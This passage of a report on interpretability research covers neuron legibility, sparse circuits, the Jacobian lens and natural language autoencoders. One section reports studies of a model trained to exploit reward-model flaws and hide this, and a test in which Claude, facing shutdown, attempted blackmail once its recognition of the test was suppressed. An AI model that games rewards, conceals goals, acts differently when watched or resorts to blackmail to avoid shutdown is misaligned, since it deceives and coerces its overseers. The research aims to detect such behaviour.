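A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have only one effect. Two posts by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examine neurons by what they add to the residual stream. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two very different contexts. One prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John.

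Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to find the meaning of each output vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because the lens detects concepts that a model can express, this is weaker evidence about neuron outputs that have no name.

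The "John" neuron is also one of the easier kinds to describe, because it is in layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where many units simply make a particular word more likely. Another of their findings is more informative about late layers in general. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If late layers used a fundamentally different code from earlier ones, outputs moved there from earlier layers should have lost their meaning.

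Single neurons rarely hold a whole fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Concepts also seem to be spread across neurons. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports that the days of the week share a core group of neurons, while other neurons distinguish one day from another. A description of "Monday" would therefore have to cover a group of neurons, even if each neuron in the group is legible.

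Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They selected neurons by reading about their inputs and outputs, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately trained into the model and hidden.

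These are good results for descriptions that people or AI agents can read before choosing a neuron. But a language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, so success with the best ones is weak evidence about the typical neuron.

### Circuits made of neurons

If each neuron contributed a little to everything, a researcher would need a huge number of them to explain even a simple behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". The researchers measured how much the model preferred the correct verb form, then looked for the smallest set of neurons that preserved this preference.

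Let $m(M)$ be the preference in the full model, $m(C)$ the preference when every neuron outside the set $C$ is fixed at its average, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference when all neurons are fixed. The set's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the three preferences were 4.0, 3.8 and 0, faithfulness would be 95%. The researchers also ran the reverse test, called completeness, where they held the neurons in the set fixed and left the others alone. If the set is complete, the preference should disappear.

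A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons came close to perfect scores on both tests. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller, and they sometimes had to include the SAE's error term, which has no description.

Arora and colleagues attribute the advantage of SAEs in earlier comparisons to two choices. Researchers had usually measured the vector that an MLP layer adds to the stream, whose coordinates are not neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's importance eliminated the rest of the difference. The old method averages many slightly different estimates, which can be noisy. The new one holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their values for the current input, so it needs only one calculation. The team still tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

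Agreement is a simple task because the answer depends on whether one noun is singular or plural. In a harder task, the model had to identify the state a city is in and then name that state's capital. The researchers found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the answer by steering them. These groups had clear roles, which a small circuit doesn't guarantee, since each of 200 neurons could still be hard to describe.

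### Larger models use more neurons per token

A circuit for one behaviour can be small even when the network as a whole uses a very large number of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons the whole network uses in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they counted how many of the strongest activations it must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues.

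In all four families of dense models, which have no router and use every neuron on every token, the share of neurons fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
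| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from setting the limit at 2.9% of a model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so their limit is stricter in absolute terms. It is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0 but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. This difference seems unlikely to explain a 20-fold increase by itself.

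inneratom-ai also questions how sparse the model in the companion paper is. Besides the experts that the router chooses, that model has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the limit.

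The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert only processes the tokens the router sends it, so much of the sorting happens before its neurons respond. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the researchers replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on the model in the companion paper, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is present.

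These numbers help explain how Cammarata can be optimistic about understanding individual neurons while other researchers remain pessimistic about understanding whole networks. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay offers little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect ten-word description, describing the 286,000 neurons needed for one token would take almost three million words. Those descriptions would also leave out how the neurons affect one another, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

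In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that descriptions should be tested on text unlike the text they were based on, such as random words, prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For example, labelling a neuron "Colorado" adds little if the prompt already mentions Denver. This standard is hardest to meet in novel situations, where understanding a network would be most useful.

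### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

The residual stream could be hard to read even if most neurons are easy to read. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that trained transformers probably use superposition to compress features in the stream but not in the MLP neurons. The claim applies to networks at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity does not need to compress features.

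One reason is that the stream, with its limited space, has a greater need for compression. Another is noise. Suppose a layer reads one feature from a stream with 4,096 dimensions while 50 others are active at strength 1, all in random directions. The typical interference is then

$$\sqrt{50/4096} \approx 0.11$$

A neuron's nonlinear function can remove much of this noise by filtering out weak signals. If the neurons also stored overlapping features, they would add noise where the network could otherwise remove it. Linsefors thinks correcting the extra errors would probably take more resources than the compression saved.

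Some direct evidence also comes from VPD, a method that splits a network's weights into simpler parts. It found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons, whereas we would expect more under superposition. VPD could have missed parts or merged them, so the true number may be higher.

Of the toy networks described earlier, the one with 50 neurons and 100 features normally dropped half the features rather than overlap them, as Linsefors would predict. But Newgas's network shared its neurons among pairs of inputs even when it had enough neurons not to, so the absence of superposition doesn't guarantee that neurons are legible.

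### What legible neurons mean for step 3

Step 3 of the four-step argument is the claim that late layers use high-dimensional, nonlinear mixed codes. Its most visible support was late neurons that no label seemed to fit, because they resembled neurons researchers had recorded in the prefrontal cortex. The retrained InceptionV1 weakens that support considerably. If better architecture makes the last layer legible without changing the network's size or task, then abstract processing does not by itself make neurons uninterpretable.

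But a neuron can be legible and still mix variables nonlinearly. For example, a gated neuron might have $g \cdot x = 4$ if the first name is "Michael" and 0 otherwise, and $u \cdot x = 2$ if the surname is "Jordan" and 0 otherwise. Its activation is 7.9 when both names are present and zero in the other three conditions. The interaction is also 7.9, so the neuron's entire response is nonlinear mixing. An analysis of variance would class it with the monkeys' prefrontal neurons, yet "Michael Jordan" describes it perfectly. Because gated neurons multiply two sums, we should expect nonlinear mixing in every layer of models that use them, including the early ones.

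Legible neurons also don't imply low dimensionality. A thousand neurons that each respond to a different person can occupy a thousand dimensions. Step 3 could therefore be true of the mathematics of late layers without implying that their neurons are unreadable. The sceptic would have to rely more on step 2, the claim that no short sum of features can reproduce the code. The 286,000 neurons per token support that claim for a complete account of a large model's predictions, but the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement show that an account of one behaviour can be much shorter.

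The neurons with the clearest labels respond to or promote names and places, such as John, Colorado and the Titanic. These are much easier to recognise than the goals and decisions that made the prefrontal cortex seem a good comparison for late layers.

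## What has been read of goals, plans and intermediate reasoning

The four-step argument is about goals and decisions, so the most direct test of it is to find a plan or an unspoken step of reasoning inside a network, read it, and check that changing it changes what the network does. Researchers have done this in several versions of Claude, using three quite different methods.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

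Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to continue with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) investigated when the model selects the rhyme. They trained a sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE, to replace the model's MLP layers, and traced which features drove which others. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

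They then suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" there instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". So a feature's one-word label predicted its effect several words later.

Much of the computation remained unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a good graph of features leaves out the dictionary's error terms. It also takes each attention head's pattern as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another.

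### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to label neuron outputs, needs no trained dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find the words a model is ready to say, now or later. It works in three steps:

1. Nudge the residual stream at layer ℓ and position $t$ by a tiny amount, and measure how the final layer's vectors change at that position and every later one. The matrix of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
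2. Average the Jacobians over many positions and 1,000 passages of text.
3. To read an activation, multiply it by the averaged matrix and convert the result into token scores, as the model does after its last layer.

In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

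Here $W_U$ is the model's own matrix for turning a final vector into token scores, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each token also has its own direction at each layer, which researchers can add, remove or swap.

Because the lens averages effects across contexts, it can miss a direction whose large effects cancel out. Suppose a nudge along one direction changes the score of "spider" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three contexts. The average is 0.5, so the lens links that direction to "spider". A nudge along another direction changes the score by 1.5, −0.7 and −0.8. Its effect is larger in every context, but the average is zero, so the lens does not link that direction to "spider".

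Nonlinear mixing can make the meaning of a direction depend on the context. The lens is therefore biased towards directions that mean the same thing in every context. It can show that part of a late layer is legible, but its success is weak evidence about the rest.

### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by percentage depth, from 0 to 100. Before about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. From about 38 to 92, they often show concepts that are in neither the input nor the next word, and a concept tends to stay near the top of the list for several tokens. After 92, the readouts switch to the word the model is about to write.

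The researchers call the middle band a workspace, after global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, and that this makes the information conscious. Whether anything similar makes a language model conscious is a separate question.

In this numbering, the late layers start at 50 and mostly lie inside the workspace. Only about the last 8% of layers behave like output layers. A concept that can be read at layer 70 is therefore better evidence against the sceptic than one that can be read at layer 97.

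The lower boundary might have been an artefact of the lens, so the researchers also tested it without the lens. They replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' starting vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. The upper boundary is less well supported, because the team chose it after looking at the data and has no principled definition of where the workspace ends.

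### Swapping a step of reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and recall how many legs it has. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant":

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h, \qquad V = [\,v_{\mathrm{spider}}\;\; v_{\mathrm{ant}}\,]$$

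The matrix $V^{+}$ finds the amounts $c$ of the two directions that best fit the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps these amounts. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it contains 0.5 and 3 after the swap. The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

In 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the unspoken step produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the answers themselves took effect later in the network than swapping the unspoken step, by a median of about 17%, so the model evidently used the step before it had the answer. This makes it less likely that swapping the step changed the answer directly, which could happen if the "ant" direction already contained some "6".

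In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds this persuasive. He and two students reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, but in some of the prompts they examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the step before it.

A calculation with several steps shows the order more clearly. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. The result of each step reaches the top of the lens in the order the calculation requires, starting with 21 at about layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

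Another experiment comes closer to reading a decision. The prompt contained a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, and reply with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping the directions for these words between the two prompts reversed the reply in both cases.

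The correct letter depends on both the strategy and the last choice. If the last choice had been B, "repeat" would mean B and "switch" would mean A, so finding the letter is the same problem as detecting when exactly one of two variables is true. The lens revealed the strategy but not how the model combined it with the last choice. Nanda makes the general point that the lens finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about the algorithm that computes them.

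The rhyme experiment also works with the lens. After "The soldier marched into the night," Claude's second line was "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the planned ending influenced the wording that led up to it.

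### The same direction in different questions

To test whether the lens directions work like an abstract code, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" across many questions. The model then gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question, so several later computations evidently use the same direction to identify the country.

The swaps often failed. The team tried 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, each with four kinds of question. The new answer ranked first in 76 cases (40%), or 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's direction was already weak. The model may represent small numbers somewhere else, or along directions that don't match any single token.

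### What suppression impairs and spares

To find out what the workspace is for, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to produce next, so that the removal would disrupt reasoning rather than output.

Performance on multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero when the range was wide. Summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But the model answered multiple-choice questions, judged the sentiment of a text and found answers in a passage almost as well as before. Its performance on school maths problems also fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

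A model can use the same piece of information in both kinds of task. While a model read a Spanish passage, researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The swapped direction determined what the model reported about the language, while something else kept it writing in Spanish.

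The character counts that Claude uses to break lines behave similarly. During ordinary line breaking, no count appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the first letter of the count, the numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model can therefore copy a quantity from a form that doesn't show up in the lens into one that does, when it needs the quantity to answer a question.

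### Less than a tenth of the activity

All of these results come from a small part of the network's activity. About 25 lens directions are active at a typical position in the workspace, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would. They represent even fewer separate ideas, because related words tend to appear together. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, only one or two of those words were present at any layer.

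A sceptic could reasonably ask what the other 90% is doing. Gurnee and colleagues answered part of this question by finding each unspoken concept without the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then split the resulting vector into a part that lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part made up only about 10% to 15% of the variance. They tested both parts on 90 two-step prompts:

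| What the researchers swapped | Share of prompts where the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens part only | 61% |
| The remainder only | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens directions held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to rebuild the concept along lens directions. Variance is therefore a poor guide to what matters for this kind of reasoning. In tasks that don't use the workspace, however, most of the effect comes from the remainder. The team also compared the lens with SAE features and found that features outside the workspace mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping. This suggests that much of the remainder is mundane, but some of it could still be both important and unreadable.

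The prompts also favour the lens, because the hidden step in each has a short name. Nobody has an equally good test for steps without names.

### A closer match to prefrontal cortex

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, discuss the parallels with the brain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In their theory, the brain's workspace depends on neurons with long fibres, which are densest in prefrontal cortex and a few other regions. If the analogy is right, the band from layer 38 to layer 92 is a better counterpart to prefrontal cortex than "the late layers", because the match is based on function rather than depth. This band is also where people can most easily read the network's unspoken reasoning.

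Dehaene and Naccache also see important differences between the transformer and the brain. The transformer lacks feedback loops, and its lens directions have no neurons of their own because they run through the same units that carry everything else. They think the brain probably does have dedicated cells for this purpose, but they mention recent recordings from prefrontal cortex that may show overlapping directions there too. If so, mixed neurons would be no more of an obstacle to finding nameable content in prefrontal cortex than they are in Claude.

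In one test that grew out of their suggestions, the model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to either name the country or give a different one. When the researchers removed the "France" direction early in the workspace, the model could still name France, but when told to give a different country, it said "France" roughly five times as often. When they removed the direction late in the workspace, the model became less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The label "France" is correct in both places, but predicting the effect of removing the direction also requires knowing the depth.

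### What a list of words leaves out

The lens has one direction for each token, so it can only identify concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. An abstract plan with no short name may be spread over many tokens or not appear at all. The readout also lacks grammar. Gurnee and colleagues note that a list of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some readouts make no sense to anyone, and the team hasn't measured how often this happens.

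Qwen's tokens include some whole Chinese phrases. Nanda's team found that phrases meaning "what does this mean" appeared when a sentence was ambiguous, for example when it was unclear whether a line came from a poem. Pushing activations away from these phrases made the model worse at working out the context. These early results suggest that similar steps in other models may be missed because no single token in their English-based vocabularies names them.

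The lens may not work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt to replicate it on GPT-2. The lens may have had little to find there, because a small, early model may do little reasoning that it doesn't write out.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey developed the J++ lens because some token positions add a lot of noise to the averaged Jacobian (*Circuits Updates*, 2026). They group similar activations, compute a separate Jacobian for each group, and combine these using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. The result is still one matrix per layer, and it finds unspoken steps more reliably than the original lens. But it only reads out single tokens, so it still has trouble with concepts that no single token names.

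### Goals the model does not mention

A reading of a long-term goal is harder to check than a reading of a step in a puzzle, because researchers seldom know the right answer. One solution is to train a known goal into a model. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had been taught that reward models give such recipes higher scores. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were often among the 25 strongest words in the lens, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal.

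Nanda was impressed by this result but doubts how far it generalises. Training a model on one narrow theme may make that theme unusually prominent in its activations, whereas a goal that developed by accident might be much fainter.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "test scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. This suggests that the model had refrained partly because it recognised the test. The simpler explanation Nanda suggests for part of the effect is that removing those directions stops the model from writing that the scenario is fake, and what it writes influences what it does next.

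The word "leverage" is also ambiguous here. It could mean that the model was considering blackmail or that it had noticed someone else could resort to it. A goal relates an agent to an outcome, and a list of words leaves out that relation.

### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A method that writes sentences could express such relations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to work as a pair. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

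$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8, mostly at a layer two thirds of the way through versions of Claude. This is impressive for a page of text, but the typical error was still 45% to 63% as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average.

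The two models could have developed a private code, so the researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the text's ordinary meaning.

They also repeated the rabbit experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse", along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually wrote "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd. They reported a success rate of about 50%.

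Another edit is better evidence that the descriptions capture beliefs about a situation. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common. Because the edit didn't mention the desired answer, it can't have worked by simply promoting a word. However, the tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

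### Why a fluent description may be wrong

The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can write a plausible sentence whether or not the activation supports it. It was first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the text alone, under instructions to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Later training scored each description as a whole by how well the activation could be reconstructed from it, without checking whether individual claims were true. A false detail on the right topic can survive because it still helps the reconstructor approximate the activation.

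The descriptions contain many false claims, and the rate hardly changed during training. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that didn't appear in the passage. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

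Researchers could check these claims only because they were about the input text. When a description attributes a suspicion or intention to the model, there is usually nothing to check it against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other methods.

In one auditing test, AI agents investigated a model with the same hidden goal of exploiting reward models. Agents given the descriptions could find the root cause without seeing the model's training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But according to the technology site Noqta (2026), agents with the descriptions succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the alternatives.

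Here too, the descriptions depended on the layer. Those from a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, and sometimes even named the fictional study that had taught the model about them. Those from two thirds of the way through named individual habits, such as a preference for chocolate, but not the general goal behind them. The goal may be less legible in late layers, or the model may have already worked out what the goal required in this case and no longer needed to represent it.

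### Is a paragraph a decomposition?

Decomposing an activation means dividing it into parts that someone can name, measure and remove separately, and that together reconstruct the whole. A paragraph describing an activation doesn't decompose it, because recovering most of the activation's variance from the text requires a second language model, and nobody can identify which part of the activation a given sentence describes.

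You could recover parts by deleting one claim at a time and seeing how the reconstruction changes. But the effect of deleting a claim may depend on what else the paragraph says. To check, you could delete claim A alone, claim B alone and both together, and see whether the two separate changes sum to the joint one, as the interaction $\Delta$ tests whether features add. If they don't, A and B form a conjunction within the paragraph.

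Natural language autoencoders therefore do little to answer step 2 of the four-step argument, which is about short sums of features. They are more relevant to step 4, the claim that no method can make a code legible if such sums can't reproduce it. The verbalizer isn't restricted to sums, so it can in principle read information that an SAE would miss. This shows that a code might still be legible when sums fail, but it doesn't disprove step 4, because the verbalizer's descriptions leave out a substantial part of each activation and contain false claims.

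The descriptions also add up to a lot of text. At 500 tokens per activation, describing one layer of a 1,000-token text takes half a million tokens. Although each description is short enough to read, an account of a whole computation is too long for a person unless another model first picks out what matters.

### Concepts that people had to learn

All three methods express their results in existing words. A network that has surpassed human ability may use concepts that have no words. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, is a good place to look for such concepts because it became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

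Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separated its preferred lines of play from weaker ones. They kept directions that seemed new, meaning that AlphaZero's games could account for them better than human games could. They also required each concept to be teachable to another network, which had to make better choices in unseen positions after training on positions that illustrated the concept.

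They then tried to teach the concepts to four top grandmasters. The players solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in them, and then solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set. With so few players, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts and how much from getting used to this kind of puzzle.

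The grandmasters learned from examples, without a written definition, and choosing AlphaZero's move is a different skill from predicting when a direction will be active. So the study doesn't show that the concepts meet this report's definition of legibility. But it does suggest that whether people can understand a feature depends partly on what they have had a chance to learn. A direction that looks meaningless today might get a short name once enough people have studied examples of it.

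The researchers discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another network, so the study doesn't measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The pupils were also among the best chess players in the world, and the same examples would probably mean very little to a beginner.

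## Arguments that legibility is limited in principle

Grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but however many such experiments succeed or fail, they can't show that every concept in a network is learnable or that some concept isn't. Step 4 of the four-step argument covers every method, including those nobody has invented, so defending it requires something close to a proof. Several theorems and philosophical arguments are relevant, though none was developed to defend step 4 and some count against it.

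### Too few dimensions for the variables

A network that must represent many variables with few numbers may have to scramble them. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that the best network scrambles them under certain conditions.

In their model, the world has $n$ hidden variables, such as the brightness of a scene or the formality of a text, which form a vector $z$. The network receives an input that contains all the information in $z$ in a different form. An encoder turns this input into $m$ numbers, $h(z)$, and a linear readout turns those numbers into probabilities for a set of labels $y$. The true probabilities $p$ and the network's predictions $q$ are

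$$p(y \mid z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^* z), \qquad q(y \mid z) = \mathrm{softmax}(U\,h(z))$$

The crucial quantity is the rank of $W^*$, which Zhou and Klindt call $n'$. It is the number of independent weighted sums of the variables that affect the label. If a thousand variables affect the label through only three independent weighted sums, $n'$ is 3.

When $m$ is at least $n'$, the encoder with the lowest loss is linear in the hidden variables, apart from a component that doesn't affect the readout's output. When $m$ is smaller than $n'$, it is nonlinear for all but special choices of $W^*$.

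Suppose a network has one number to represent two variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the true scores of three labels are $z_1$, $z_2$ and $-z_1-z_2$. A linear encoder might compute $z_1 - z_2$, which is 0 at both (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the network makes the same prediction at both points. But the true probability of the third label is 0.1% at (2, 2) and 99.5% at (−2, −2). A nonlinear encoder can give the two points different values.

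The proof extends this idea. Any linear encoder with too few dimensions maps at least a line of different situations to zero, where the readout gives every label the same probability. If the encoder were optimal, no small change to its output anywhere on that line could lower the loss. Zhou and Klindt show that this is possible only if the readout treats all labels alike, in which case the network gives every label the same probability on every input. Some other linear encoder does better, so the original was not optimal.

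They also tested the prediction with $n' = 8$ and between 2 and 10 encoder dimensions. Nonlinear encoders predicted better than linear ones below eight dimensions, and both were almost perfect at eight or more.

A language model's labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, of which there may be more than 100,000, while its residual stream may have only 4,096 dimensions. So $m$ could well be smaller than $n'$. But the theorem's conditions limit how far it supports the sceptic's case.

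The theorem assumes, among other things, that the hidden variables fill out a region of $n$-dimensional space, so that they can all vary a little at the same time. Sparse variables don't meet this condition. If at most 50 out of a million variables are ever nonzero together, their possible values lie on slices of at most 50 dimensions, which don't fill any region of the million-dimensional space. The theorem therefore doesn't cover sparse variables, the case that superposition is about.

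Zhou and Klindt have a more hopeful theorem for sparse variables. Suppose $m$ is at least $n'$, at most $k$ variables are active at once, and no two different settings of up to $k$ variables have the same effect on the label. Then the activation determines all the variables, even if there are many more variables than dimensions. The three directions at 120 degrees satisfy the last condition for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$, because features 1 and 2 together give (0.5, 0.87), and so does feature 3 at a strength of −1.

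Neither theorem covers sparse variables in a layer where $m$ is smaller than $n'$, which may be the case in real language models. Even variables that are guaranteed to be recoverable can still be hard to find. In Zhou and Klindt's experiments, a sparse decoder with supervision recovered the variables almost perfectly. A dictionary that learned from the activations alone, as an SAE does, reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active.

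The theorem also concerns a layer that feeds directly into a linear readout. In a transformer, that is the vector after the last layer. Many nonlinear steps lie between a middle layer and the output, so the result doesn't establish whether the middle layer's code is linear.

Most importantly, a nonlinear code can still be legible. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count along a twisting curve, and a short phrase is enough to describe it. The theorem sets no minimum length for a description, and it doesn't even establish how far the best code is from a linear one. It therefore gives some support to step 2, which is about sums of features, but none to step 4. Networks that are short of space may also simply represent broader categories. The neurons in Cammarata's smaller image networks did this, which made them less specific but no harder to describe.

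### Storing a feature and reading it

Even if a network stores its features as directions, a dot product may not be enough to read them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as equivalent. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of the features' directions. Linear access means that a dot product recovers each feature's strength to within a small error $\varepsilon$.

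Suppose there are $m$ possible features and at most $k$ of them are active at once. Ignoring constants, the number of dimensions $d$ that a layer needs is

$$d \approx k \log\frac{m}{k} \;\;\text{(any decoder)}, \qquad \frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k} \;\lesssim\; d \;\lesssim\; k^2 \log m \;\;\text{(dot products only)}$$

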